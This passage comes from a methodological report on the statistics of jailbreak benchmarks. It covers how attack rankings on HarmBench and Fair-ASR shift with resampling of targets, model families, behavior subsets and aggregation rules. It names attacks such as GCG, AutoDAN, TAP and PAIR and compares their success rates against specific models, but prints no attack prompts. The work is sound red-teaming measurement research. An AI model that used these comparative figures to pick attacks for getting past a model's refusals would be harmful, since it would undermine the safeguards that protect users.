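The correct variance replaces both brackets and $c$ with 1. In a table with many rows and many columns, the brackets are close to 1 and $c$ is close to 3, so the bootstrap is slightly too wide. With Fair-ASR's dimensions, $c$ is 2.6 but the bracket for targets is only 0.8. When targets account for most of the variance, as they do for Best-of-N and TAP, this bracket has more effect than $c$, and the bootstrap is too narrow.

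Adding more behaviors can't fix this, because the number of targets has to grow too. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the two-way bootstrap becomes valid for averages and smooth functions of them as both numbers grow. Ranks are not smooth functions, so the problem with near-ties also remains. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the independent redraw to three or more sets of units, so a benchmark with enough judges or repeated runs could redraw those at the same time.

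### Model families as blocks

Both kinds of target redraw assume that the targets are independent, but many are related models. GCG led AutoDAN by 32.0, 29.2 and 34.7 points on the three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. These are close to three measurements of the same thing, because all three would probably have changed if Meta had trained the models differently.

Redrawing the 19 targets one by one leaves out all three Llama 2 models in only 4% of draws. It therefore almost never produces the case where GCG ranks fourth, although Mazeika and colleagues could easily have run a study without Llama 2. As with related requests, the remedy is to treat each family as a block and redraw whole blocks. With the 12 families in the table above, Llama 2 is then missing from 35% of draws.

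The matching formula adds up the deviations within each family before squaring them, so that models which deviate in the same direction count together. With $G$ families, leads $d_t$ and an average lead $\bar d$,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{families}} = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big(\sum_{t \in g}(d_t-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

Resampling the targets raises the standard error of GCG's lead over AutoDAN from 3.8 points to 5.9. TAP's lead over PAIR remains clear because its standard error rises only from 1.2 points to 1.4.

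Resampling in blocks leaves fewer independent units, which is a serious problem for small tables. Fair-ASR has three families, so only 27 draws of blocks are possible. TAP leads Best-of-N in seven of them, or 26%. These 27 draws are too few to give a useful interval. The table that leaves out one family at a time is more informative because it shows which models the ranking depends on.

It isn't obvious which models belong to the same family. Vicuna and Orca 2 were both trained from Llama 2's pretrained weights, so grouping by ancestry would put them in the same block as Llama 2 Chat. Yet GCG's average lead over AutoDAN was 32.0 points on Llama 2 Chat, 0.5 on Vicuna and −22.1 on Orca 2. Merging the seven Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna and Orca 2 models into one block would lower the standard error from 5.9 points to 2.8, because large leads in opposite directions cancel within the block. For this comparison,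 the training after pretraining seems to matter more than shared pretrained weights. A careful analyst would try more than one grouping and report the least favorable result.

Grouping by company has a similar weakness. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested 82 models from 24 providers. One baseline predicted a model's ASR from the average of other models by the same provider. They predicted it better by asking the model as few as five questions and combining its ASR on those questions with the ASRs of models that had answered similarly. Defenses borrowed from the most similar model also worked better than those borrowed from a model by the same provider. They studied how vulnerable a model is overall rather than which attack works best on it, but their results suggest that answers to a few questions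 could define better blocks than company names do.

The simple version of block resampling copies every member of a drawn family. A variant described in *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) draws clusters and then resamples the errors within each one. With families of one to three models, there is very little to resample in the second step.

### The same recipe, trained again

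Treating a developer's models as a family block assumes that they resemble each other because they share training data and methods. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, posted in October, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how far that resemblance goes by asking whether a model retrained from scratch in the same way would fall to the same jailbreaks.

Language models first learn to predict text from a huge collection (pretraining), then learn to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones (post-training). In each stage, a number called a seed controls the random choices. The pretraining seed sets the model's initial parameters and the order of the text. In this study, the post-training seed set only the order of the training examples.

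The experiment used 25 data recipes, which are ways of selecting and filtering pretraining text. For each recipe, Chang and colleagues took three existing one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave each model the same post-training twice, with different seeds, for a total of 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge model labeled every answer as a refusal or not.

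For 1,212 of those prompts, the jailbreak is one of 91 fixed templates wrapped around a harmful request from HarmBench. Ranking the templates by how often each model failed to refuse gives a ranking of attacks for every model, and comparing these rankings between pairs of models gives the following results:

| What differs between the two models | Best template stays best | Rank correlation of the 91 templates | Leads of 10–20 points that reverse |
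|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 67% | 0.980 | 2.2% |
| Pretraining seed | 27% | 0.741 | 25.3% |
| Pretraining seed and data recipe | – | 0.713 | 26.6% |

The rank correlation is Spearman's rho, corrected for the noise from judging each prompt on only 20 answers. Agreement drops mostly with the new pretraining run. Changing the data as well makes little further difference, even though the recipes use quite different collections of text.

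The 27% figure makes the rankings look less stable than they are. With 91 templates, several are likely to be close to the top, and a slightly different model can promote any of them. The best template differed a third of the time even between the two models that shared a pretraining run. A rank correlation of 0.741 also means that strong templates usually stay fairly strong. The reversals of large leads are stronger evidence of instability. An advantage of 10 to 20 points on one model would look like a clear win in most papers, yet a quarter of such advantages reversed after retraining. Of the leads above 20 points, 8.9% reversed, compared with 0.05% when only the post-training seed changed.

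Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed on their own hardware. The resulting models agreed with the original only slightly more than models with different seeds did. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out parallel calculations were enough to make the runs diverge, so a developer could not reproduce a model's weaknesses by reusing its seed.

They also checked whether errors by the judge could explain the results. The judge misses many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, which an audit lowered to 27.8%. But when two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely than models from different runs. This supports the general finding, but four models are too few to check the ranking of templates.

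The main limitation is that all the models have at most one billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current commercial systems. The difference between a shared and a new pretraining run also appeared in models of 150 million and 300 million parameters, but that range is too narrow to show what would happen in models hundreds of times larger. Repeating the test at scale would take a lot of compute, since even one run of a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 15,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Another limitation is that the templates are fixed texts, and an attack that adapts to the target's answers might keep its rank better.

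Post-training was also the same for all 150 models. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data used in post-training. Across all the jailbreak prompts, this had a larger effect on which prompts worked than a new pretraining run did. On the 1,212 template prompts alone, the new pretraining run had the larger effect, with a correlation of 0.773, compared with 0.821 after the change of safety data. The template rankings in the table may therefore depend less on the choice of safety data than the study's overall results do.

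If the finding carries over to larger models, each target in a benchmark is one draw from the models its developer might have produced. The benchmark's results then depend partly on chance, and testing more behaviors cannot reveal how much. All 150 of these models would usually be labeled as one family, since they share an architecture and a post-training method. Testing only one model per family would therefore be a poor way to save money.

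### Whether the targets should count as fixed

People who run a service on GPT-4o can reasonably object to resampling the targets. They want to know which attacks break GPT-4o, and resampling would add uncertainty about a hypothetical population of language models that doesn't interest them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* fits this view, because its estimand applies to one given system.

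The objection holds for the claim about new behaviors, as long as the named targets stay unchanged, and it removes some of the doubts above. With the five Fair-ASR targets fixed, Best-of-N's lead of 11.0 points over TAP has a standard error of at most 4.1 points, so Best-of-N would very probably still lead on new behaviors.

The GPT-4o column, where TAP leads by 30.5 points, is more useful to somebody who cares about GPT-4o than the average over five models, which puts the wrong attack first for that service. Treating the targets as fixed is a good reason to read one column, or to average over the models an organization runs, weighted by use, but it only weakly supports the plain average that produces most published rankings.

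Some cases fall in between. A regulator might be responsible for $M$ models and have results for a random $m$ of them. Survey statisticians then multiply the standard error over targets by

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{m}{M}},$$

which is zero when every model has been tested. If Fair-ASR's five targets were a random half of ten models that mattered, the standard error of Best-of-N's lead would fall from 13.9 points to 9.8. That is still almost as large as the lead.

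The objection fails when a paper claims that its attack is stronger than another without naming the target, or when a developer is choosing attacks to test the next model. Even a minor version change can matter. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a single persuasive message with no follow-up succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. On the newer model, its success rate was within a percentage point of that of a full tree search. A team that had dropped persuasion from its tests because it rarely worked on Fable 5 would have missed one of the more effective attacks on Fable 5.1.

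## Different subsets of behaviors

Researchers often test only some of a benchmark's behaviors, and the effect on the ranking depends on how they choose them. A random subset measures the same thing as the full list with less data, so any change in the ranking is noise. But if they deliberately choose certain behaviors, such as all the requests about weapons, they are measuring something different, and the ranking can change no matter how many behaviors they include.

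HarmBench has subsets of both kinds. Mazeika and colleagues split the list into a validation set, for tuning attacks, and a test set for final scores. They sampled at random within categories and then adjusted the numbers by hand, so both sets have nearly the same mix. Here are the averages for the three leading attacks over the 19 complete targets, in percent:

| Attack | Test set (about 320 textual behaviors) | Validation set (about 80) |
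|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| TAP-Transfer | 54.1 | 51.7 |
| AutoDAN | 52.4 | 52.2 |

AutoDAN and TAP-Transfer trade places, which is unsurprising with only 80 behaviors in one of the sets. If $s$ is the standard deviation of one attack's lead from behavior to behavior, the lead on a random $k$ of $n$ behaviors differs from the lead on the full list with a standard error of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{1-\frac{k}{n}}.$$

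For two equally good attacks that disagree on 30% of behaviors, $s$ is 55 points. Running 50 of 200 behaviors gives a standard error of 6.7 points. For a claim about new behaviors, the second factor drops out and the standard error rises to 7.7 points.

### HarmBench by category

Standard, contextual and copyright behaviors are chosen subsets. The averages below, calculated from the published tables, again cover the 19 complete targets:

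| Attack | Standard (200) | Contextual (100) | Copyright (100) | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.1 | 74.8 | 4.6 | 54.3 |
| TAP-Transfer | 66.7 | 76.2 | 5.0 | 53.6 |
| AutoDAN | 69.2 | 66.9 | 4.1 | 52.3 |
| TAP | 64.4 | 69.8 | 6.3 | 51.2 |
| PAIR | 54.2 | 68.2 | 5.9 | 45.7 |

GCG ranks first overall but doesn't lead in any category. On standard behaviors it is tied with AutoDAN, with a gap of less than one success in 3,800. On contextual behaviors AutoDAN is last of the five, 9.3 points behind TAP-Transfer. TAP-Transfer does better relative to AutoDAN on contextual behaviors than on standard ones for 16 of the 19 targets, so no single unusual model explains this. Fair-ASR's main table covers only the standard behaviors, so its ranking may not hold for contextual requests.

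The copyright column has little to do with how strong an attack is. For other behaviors, a response counts as a success if the model clearly tries to comply, even if its code has errors. Mazeika and colleagues thought that an attempt to reproduce a song would be too hard to tell from a text inspired by it, so they require the protected text itself. An attack therefore can't succeed unless the target is able to reproduce the text. The plain request, with no attack at all, averages 5.3%, more than GCG, TAP-Transfer or AutoDAN. (The paper's own row of averages for copyright gives GCG 50.7%, which must be an error, because no figure in that column exceeds 10%.)

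A language model judge might not have worked better, since *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that copyright was the category most sensitive to the wording of the judge's instructions, with a swing of 39.6 points. But the strict test means that the 100 copyright behaviors barely separate the attacks. Including them reduces GCG's lead over PAIR from 12.1 points on the other 300 behaviors to 8.6 on all 400.

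### Category weights

Suppose the library's list contains 80 detective novels and 20 ghost stories, and the two attacks have these success rates:

| Attack | Detective novels | Ghost stories | Average over 100 books | Average of the two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 60% | 20% | 52% | 40% |
| Repeat | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Quiz wins if every book has the same weight, and Repeat wins if both categories do. In general, if an attack leads by $g$ points in one category and trails by $h$ in the other, the order reverses when the second category's weight exceeds

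$$\frac{g}{g+h}.$$

Here that is 10/40, or 25%. For HarmBench without copyright behaviors, TAP-Transfer overtakes AutoDAN when contextual behaviors have more than 21% of the weight, and overtakes GCG when they have more than 62%. The plain average gives contextual behaviors 33% of the weight because the benchmark has 100 of them and 200 standard ones.

Contextual behaviors arguably deserve more weight. In a small test, Mazeika and colleagues used ten-minute Google searches to answer half of 20 sampled AdvBench requests but none of 20 contextual behaviors. Readers who worry mainly about harm that a search engine couldn't cause have a reason to weight contextual behaviors heavily, which could put TAP-Transfer first.

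Weighting all categories equally is not a neutral choice. With a third of the weight on each HarmBench category, TAP moves ahead of AutoDAN, 46.8% to 46.7%, because it scores higher on copyright. That is a poor reason to prefer TAP, given what the copyright test measures.

Reweighting also costs precision when it gives a small category a large weight. With weights $w_c$, and $n_c$ behaviors in category $c$ whose leads have standard deviation $s_c$, the standard error of the overall lead is

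$$\sqrt{\sum_c \frac{w_c^2 s_c^2}{n_c}}.$$

If $s_c$ is the same for both kinds of book, weighting the two kinds equally gives a standard error 25% larger than the plain average does, because half of the result then depends on 20 ghost stories.

This formula treats the mix of categories as fixed. The matching bootstrap is stratified, so it draws exactly 80 detective novels and 20 ghost stories each time and then applies the weights. An ordinary bootstrap would draw from about 12 to 28 ghost stories, so its intervals include uncertainty about the mix. Stratifying makes sense when another version of the benchmark's list would have the same mix, which is probably true of HarmBench because its category counts are round numbers.

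Stratifying by category can reduce the standard error considerably. GCG succeeds against Vicuna 7B on 90% of standard, 80% of contextual and 2% of copyright behaviors, and stratifying lowers the standard error of its overall rate from 2.4 points to 1.5. It usually helps less when estimating the difference between two attacks, because a category that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

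### Papers that use part of a list

Many papers give neither a clear rule for selecting their subset of behaviors nor the resulting list, so readers often cannot tell whether the subset was random or chosen. Beyer and colleagues report that researchers cut lists to save computing time, focus on harder requests or remove poor ones. Their examples range from 40 to 159 behaviors.

Readers may have to infer which subset of behaviors was used. For example, experiments with Best-of-N used a list of 159 behaviors, which *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) traces to HarmBench. These are probably the standard behaviors in the test set, because HarmBench's success rates for that group are multiples of 1/159. If so, the list excludes all contextual and copyright behaviors, and its results shouldn't be compared with a HarmBench average over all 400 behaviors.

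Comparisons across papers are weak even when the subsets are random. If one paper reports 60% on 50 behaviors and another reports 52% on 100 different ones, the 95% margin of error on the eight-point difference is about 17 points. Pairing results by behavior can't help much, since random subsets of 50 and 100 from a list of 400 share only 12 or 13 behaviors on average. Beyer and colleagues recommend running the full list, or a small subset that the benchmark's creators have fixed in advance.

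Studies sometimes have good reason to use only part of a behavior list. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026), a study of coding assistants, used 75 HarmBench prompts sampled across categories, along with 129 from two other lists. Human experts had to judge all 816 responses, and doing the same for the full lists would have been too much work.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used both kinds of subset. It sampled 100 HarmBench behaviors at random, so that human labelers could cover many combinations of attack and model. It then kept the 41 behaviors that automatic judges scored most accurately and released them as a benchmark, ReliableBench. Average judge accuracy rose from 57% to 70%, but some of that rise is probably luck, because the same labels were used to pick the behaviors and to measure the accuracy. An ASR on ReliableBench should contain fewer judging errors. However, it covers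 only requests that are easy to judge, and attacks may rank differently on the rest.

### Near-duplicates

A list can also accidentally give a request heavy weight by repeating it. According to *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025), 24 of 500 AdvBench entries ask how to make a bomb. An attack's ASR is therefore 4.8 points higher if it works on all 24 than if it works on none.

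In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured how similar the entries in AdvBench and HarmBench are, counting an entry as unique if its similarity to every other entry stayed below a threshold. They compared each dataset with an equally large sample of mathematics problems from GSM8K. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, against nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% duplicates against 3.5% in its comparison sample. Similar wording is a good reason to check whether outcomes are correlated, though it doesn't prove that they are.

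The earlier correction for related requests assumes groups of equal size. For unequal groups, analysts can calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent behaviors that would give the same precision. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses a formula of this kind for similar jailbreaks. Applied to $n$ equally weighted behaviors, with correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between the outcomes on behaviors $i$ and $j$, it becomes

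$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_i\sum_j \rho_{ij}}.$$

Counting distinct requests is simpler but can greatly overstate the effective sample size. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found 162 distinct queries among its 200 and concluded that ordinary intervals are too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{200/162}$, or 1.11. All the duplicates are in one set of 66 questions about laboratory protocols, which form 28 groups, the largest with 12, nine and seven members. If outcomes within a group always agreed, the formula would give an effective size of only 82 and a factor of 1.56. An effective size of 162 corresponds to a within-group correlation of only about 0.16.

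The gap arises because the average still gives a group of 12 queries 12 times the weight of a group of one. Keeping one query from each group would weight the groups equally and make 162 the right count. This would slightly change what a ranking of attacks measures, from the average over the list as written to the average over distinct requests, which is usually what readers want. Redrawing whole groups in a bootstrap keeps the original average and widens the intervals instead.

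One objection to removing duplicates is that a model may refuse one phrasing of a request and answer another. Mazeika and colleagues agree that different phrasings can be informative, but they treat rephrasing as part of the attack. This is reasonable for comparing attacks, because a benchmark with several phrasings of the same request would already include some of the rewriting that the attacks are supposed to do.

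### Selecting by difficulty

Some behaviors don't help distinguish attacks, because every attack succeeds on them or none does. Suppose attack A succeeds on 120 of 200 behaviors and B on 110, a lead of five percentage points. If every attack in the table succeeds on 70 of the behaviors and none succeeds on another 30, dropping those 100 leaves A with 50 successes out of 100 and B with 40. The lead is now ten points, but the behaviors on which only one of the two succeeds are the same as before, so the evidence that A is better is no stronger.

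This kind of trimming can change the order of the methods only when there are several targets and the researcher trims the list separately for each one. The gaps between methods then grow most on the targets that lose the most behaviors, which in effect gives those targets more weight.

The choice of which behaviors to trim also depends on which attacks are in the table. A better attack may succeed next year on a behavior that every current attack fails on, so removing that behavior would hide the improvement.

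Selecting behaviors because one particular attack failed on them is much worse. Suppose attacks A and B each succeed on 100 of 200 behaviors, 60 of them in common. On the 100 behaviors where B failed, A succeeds on 40% and B on none, although they were equally good on the full list. A paper that keeps only "hard" behaviors therefore needs to state which attacks it used to define "hard".

Benchmark designers sometimes deliberately choose items that spread out models' scores. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026), which builds tests for models that process images, uses this as one of its criteria for selecting items. This makes differences between models easier to see, but the size of a gap then depends on the selection as well as on the models.

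### Small subsets that preserve the ranking

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested how few items are needed to rank models by safety. Item response theory comes from educational testing. In their version, the probability that model $m$ responds safely to item $j$ is

$$P_{mj} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's overall safety, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. After fitting these numbers to existing results, an adaptive test gives each new model the items that are most informative about its $\theta$. Those have a large $a_j$ and a difficulty close to the model's level, so that the response is hard to predict.

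They tested the method on six benchmarks, holding out ten models for each and comparing the models' ranking on the subset with their ranking on the full list. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 gave an average Spearman correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, adaptive selection had no advantage, as 17 chosen behaviors out of 400 gave 0.90 and 17 random ones gave 0.92.

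These savings are large if a rough ordering of models is enough. But the top model can still change at a correlation of 0.90, since the correlation would be 0.94 even if ten models all swapped places with a neighbor. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), changing the benchmark and scoring mostly moved models in the middle of the ranking.

A short random list would also often leave several of the safest models tied. Of the 77 models with HarmBench results, 19 responded safely to at least 95% of the behaviors, and a model that is safe on 97% of them has about a 60% chance of a perfect score on 17 random ones. Fitted values of $\theta$ can separate such models on the full list, but they do so by giving some behaviors more influence than others, which a plain success rate does not.

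The study ranked models, so its results may not carry over to attacks. With 17 behaviors, one success changes an attack's success rate on a single target by 5.9 points, while the top four HarmBench attacks are within 3.1 points of each other on average. The formula also assumes that a model with a higher $\theta$ is more likely to respond safely to every item, and Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait. The equivalent assumption for attacks is that the stronger of two attacks is more likely to succeed on every behavior. AutoDAN and TAP-Transfer don't fit that assumption, since AutoDAN does better on standard behaviors and TAP-Transfer does better on contextual ones. A short list for ranking attacks would therefore need a fixed share of each category, regardless of which behaviors are most informative according to the fitted values.

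## Different rules for combining results

Two readers can agree on every success rate in a results table and still disagree about which attack won. A table with one ASR per attack and target contains a separate order for each target, so producing a single ranking requires an aggregation rule. Here are five rules and what each of them rewards:

- Mean ASR averages an attack's success rates over the targets. It rewards large margins wherever they occur, so a lead of 30 points on one target counts as much as a lead of three points on ten.
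- Median ASR takes the middle success rate. It rewards an attack that works well on more than half of the targets, however badly it does on the rest.
- Mean rank orders the attacks on each target separately and then averages each attack's places. It rewards finishing ahead of many rivals.
- Head-to-head majority compares two attacks at a time. The winner is the attack with the higher ASR on more targets, so the rule rewards frequent wins, however narrow.
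- Worst target takes an attack's lowest ASR. It rewards an attack that never fails completely.

The following scores come from applying each rule to the 19 HarmBench targets with complete results. They were calculated for this report from Mazeika and colleagues' published table. A lower mean rank is better, and the ranks compare only these five attacks.

| Attack | Mean ASR | Median ASR | Mean rank | Rivals beaten head to head | Worst target |
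|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54.3 | 61.5 | 2.26 | 3 | 5.5 |
| TAP-Transfer | 53.6 | 59.8 | 2.63 | 2 | 7.8 |
| AutoDAN | 52.3 | 65.5 | 2.53 | 4 | 0.5 |
| TAP | 51.2 | 57.0 | 3.34 | 1 | 9.3 |
| PAIR | 45.7 | 52.3 | 4.24 | 0 | 9.3 |

GCG ranks first by mean ASR and mean rank, AutoDAN ranks first by median and majority, and TAP and PAIR tie for first by worst target. PAIR ranks last under the other four rules.

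AutoDAN's results explain most of the disagreement. It has the highest ASR on nine targets but scores below 3% on the three Llama 2 models and 17% on R2D2. Those four low scores pull its mean down a lot, but its median would be the same if it had scored 50% on all four.

Some of these leads are very small. AutoDAN beats GCG on ten targets and loses on nine, and one of its ten wins is on Vicuna 7B, where it leads by 66.0% to 65.5%, a difference of two behaviors out of 400. If GCG had succeeded on three more behaviors there, it would have won the head-to-head comparison, but its mean would have barely changed.

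The worst-target rule scores each attack only on the target where its ASR is lowest. For both TAP and PAIR, that target is Llama 2 7B Chat, where they lead TAP-Transfer by about six behaviors. Adding targets can lower an attack's minimum but never raise it, so the scores also depend on how many models a study includes. With the closed models added, TAP's worst result falls to 2.0% and PAIR's to 2.8%, which leaves PAIR ahead of TAP.

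Mean ASR is the easiest to interpret because it is the attack's expected success rate on a target drawn at random from the table. The worst-target rule is reasonable for a tester who can run only one attack and wants to avoid a useless one. The median is harder to justify for this purpose because a developer whose model resembles Llama 2 would learn nothing from AutoDAN's high median.

### The same rules on Fair-ASR

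In the Fair-ASR results, ReNeLLM ranks first under all five rules because it has the highest ASR on every target. The order below first place again depends on the rule. CodeAttack is second by mean, but CipherChat and Best-of-N tie for second by median at 92.0%, ahead of CodeAttack at 89.5%.

PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, a more recent attack that reuses strategies it has learned, are close enough for the rule to decide their order:

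| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92.0 | 89.5 | 38.5 | 16.0 | 72.5 | 61.7 |
| PAIR | 79.5 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 78.5 | 60.8 |

AutoDAN-Turbo has the higher mean, but PAIR does better on three of the five targets. PAIR also has the higher median (74.5% to 72.5%), and its worst result is better than AutoDAN-Turbo's. AutoDAN-Turbo's lead in the mean comes entirely from the two Llama models, which belong to one family. He and colleagues report the mean in the last column, so a reader who looks only there would rank AutoDAN-Turbo first. The means differ by nine successes in 1,000, so it would be safer not to rank either method above the other.

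### Missing cells

All of these rules assume that every attack has a result on every target. HarmBench's full table has blanks, and its printed averages match the means of the filled cells.

Averaging only the filled cells gives the same result as filling each blank with the attack's own average. GCG's reported average of 54.3% is therefore the average it would have over all 29 targets if it succeeded 54.3% of the time on each of the ten it was not tested on. One of those ten is Claude 2, on which no attack in the table succeeded more than 4.8% of the time.

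The blanks also put TAP-Transfer behind AutoDAN in the printed row. On the eight closed models with no AutoDAN results, TAP-Transfer averages 32.2%, the highest of any attack run on them. AutoDAN would have to average more than 36.5% on those models to stay ahead over all 29 targets.

For somebody who can reach a model only through its inputs and outputs, one could argue that an attack that needs the model's parameters should score zero. Filling the blanks with zeros gives this order:

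| Attack | Targets with results | Average as printed | Average over 29, blanks as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19 | 54.3 | 35.6 |
| AutoDAN | 21 | 52.7 | 38.2 |
| TAP-Transfer | 29 | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| TAP | 29 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| PAIR | 29 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

If blanks are scored as zero, the top two attacks become the bottom two. Zeros are too harsh on GCG, because two of its ten blanks are for large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But whether to fill blanks with zeros or with the attack's own average depends on what the ranking is for, and no reason is given for the choice used in the printed row.

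Using only the common targets avoids guessing and is the fairest way to compare GCG with the other methods, but it discards every result on closed models, which many readers care about most. A better table would show the common-target average next to the full average, with the number of targets each covers.

Mean rank doesn't solve the problem, because the worst possible rank depends on the target. Only eight of the 16 columns have a result for Claude 2, so the worst rank there is eighth, compared with 16th on Llama 2. Head-to-head comparisons work better because each pair of attacks can be compared on all the targets they share. AutoDAN beats TAP-Transfer 11 to 10 on their shared targets, even though its mean on them is 1.7 points lower.

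### When a third attack reverses the other two

Mean rank has another weakness that has nothing to do with missing data. Suppose the library now runs five chatbots, and Repeat and Quiz have the success rates below. The mean ranks change when the library adds the Flatter attack:

| Attack | Chatbots A, B and C | Chatbots D and E | Mean rank of two attacks | Mean rank of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
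| Repeat | 60% | 20% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Quiz | 50% | 70% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Flatter | 10% | 40% | – | 2.6 |

Repeat beats Quiz on three of the five chatbots, so it has the better mean rank when only those two attacks are compared. Suppose a third attack, Flatter, is added. It does worse than Quiz on every chatbot but better than Repeat on D and E, where Repeat falls from second place to third. Quiz then has the best mean rank, even though its success rates and Repeat's are unchanged.

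A rule satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives if the order of two attacks depends only on the results of those two. Mean ASR, the median and the worst-target rule all satisfy it, because they score each attack using only its own results. Head-to-head majority satisfies it for any given pair.

In HarmBench, the order of AutoDAN and GCG by mean rank depends on which other methods are included. When only these two are compared, AutoDAN leads with a mean rank of 1.47 to GCG's 1.53. Adding TAP-Transfer puts GCG ahead, 1.84 to 1.95. With all 16 columns, including the plain request, AutoDAN drops to fourth with a mean rank of 4.39, just behind TAP. It ranks last on two of the Llama 2 models because even weak attacks succeed there 1% or 2% of the time. Including those attacks therefore worsens AutoDAN's mean rank far more than its rivals'.

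The same thing happens in Fair-ASR. PAIR beats AutoDAN-Turbo on three of five targets, but in the full ranking of 11 attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo has the better mean rank (6.6 versus 6.8).

The reversal has some justification. Flatter's place between Quiz and Repeat on chatbots D and E indicates that Quiz has a wide lead there, which ranking only Quiz and Repeat couldn't show. But the success rates already measure that lead, so there is little reason to infer it from whichever other attacks somebody happened to test. A researcher could also exploit the rule by adding weak variants that rank between their own attack and its main rival.

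### Arrow's theorem

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark as an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. In a red teaming table, the targets would be the voters and the attacks the candidates. The analogy makes Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950s result about voting, relevant to benchmarks.

The theorem concerns ordinal rules, which use only the order of the attacks on each target and ignore the size of the gaps. In the version Zhang and Hardt prove, with at least three targets and at least three attacks, no ordinal rule can meet all of these conditions:

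- Universality: the rule produces a complete ranking for every possible combination of orders on the targets.
- Pareto efficiency: if one attack beats another on every target, it ranks higher overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if two attacks keep the same order on every target, adding or removing other attacks doesn't change their overall order.
- Non-dictatorship: no single target settles the order of every pair of attacks regardless of the other targets.

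Mean rank fails the independence condition, as the Flatter example shows. Head-to-head majority sometimes produces no ranking because its results can form a cycle. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, four of nine tasks rank three models in the order 1, 2, 3; three rank them 2, 3, 1; and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five.

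The theorem shows only that every ordinal rule fails on some possible table, so a ranking of attacks on a particular table need not be arbitrary. For example, ReNeLLM wins on all five Fair-ASR targets, so any Pareto-efficient rule puts it first. Circles are also possible but not certain. There are none among the five HarmBench attacks above or the 11 attacks in Fair-ASR, although Best-of-N and Rainbow Teaming tie in Fair-ASR.

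The theorem also does not apply to mean ASR, which is a cardinal rule because it uses the size of the gaps. Using the mean assumes that a point of ASR is worth the same on every target. Zhang and Hardt point out that this is doubtful when tasks use different scales or when progress is easier on some tasks than on others. Success rates share a unit, but raising an attack's ASR from 1% to 10% on Llama 2 is probably a bigger achievement than raising it from 60% to 69% on Vicuna, even though both gains raise the mean by the same amount.

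### Diverse targets and unstable rankings

Arrow's theorem gives no indication of how serious these problems are in practice, so Zhang and Hardt measured them. For diversity, they used the extent to which tasks disagree about the order of the models. In red teaming terms, let $P_a$ be the sum of attack $a$'s places over $m$ targets, with $k$ attacks and an average sum of $\bar P$. Then

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{12\sum_a (P_a-\bar P)^2}{m^2(k^3-k)},$$

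which is 0 if every target gives the same order and close to 1 if the orders are random.

To measure sensitivity, they looked for the largest change in the ranking that an irrelevant alteration could cause. For ordinal benchmarks, they added weaker models and checked whether the best ones changed order. For cardinal benchmarks, they shrank the gaps between models on a task without reordering them, for example by replacing some of the correct answers with random ones.

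They found that sensitivity rose with diversity in seven cardinal and 11 ordinal benchmarks. None had a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between a benchmark whose tasks all agree, which is perfectly stable, and one whose tasks rank models at random. Their sensitivity measure is a worst case, so it shows how much somebody could change a ranking rather than how much the ranking would normally change.

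By this measure, the five HarmBench attacks have a diversity of 0.75 and the 11 Fair-ASR attacks 0.23. The gap exaggerates the difference between the benchmarks, because the HarmBench figure covers only strong attacks with similar averages, while Fair-ASR includes some that are weak almost everywhere. Still, 0.75 is high enough to expect the ranking by mean success rate to be unstable. If HarmBench had doubled the list of behaviors for the three Llama 2 models by adding requests on which every attack fails, all success rates on those models would be half as large, and the order of attacks on each target would stay the same. But GCG's mean would fall to 51.7%, behind TAP-Transfer at 52.7% and AutoDAN at 52.2%.

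This is a reason to publish results for each target, but not to choose targets that give similar rankings. A benchmark of 19 nearly identical models would produce a very stable ranking that applied to only one kind of model.

### How many results it takes to change the winner

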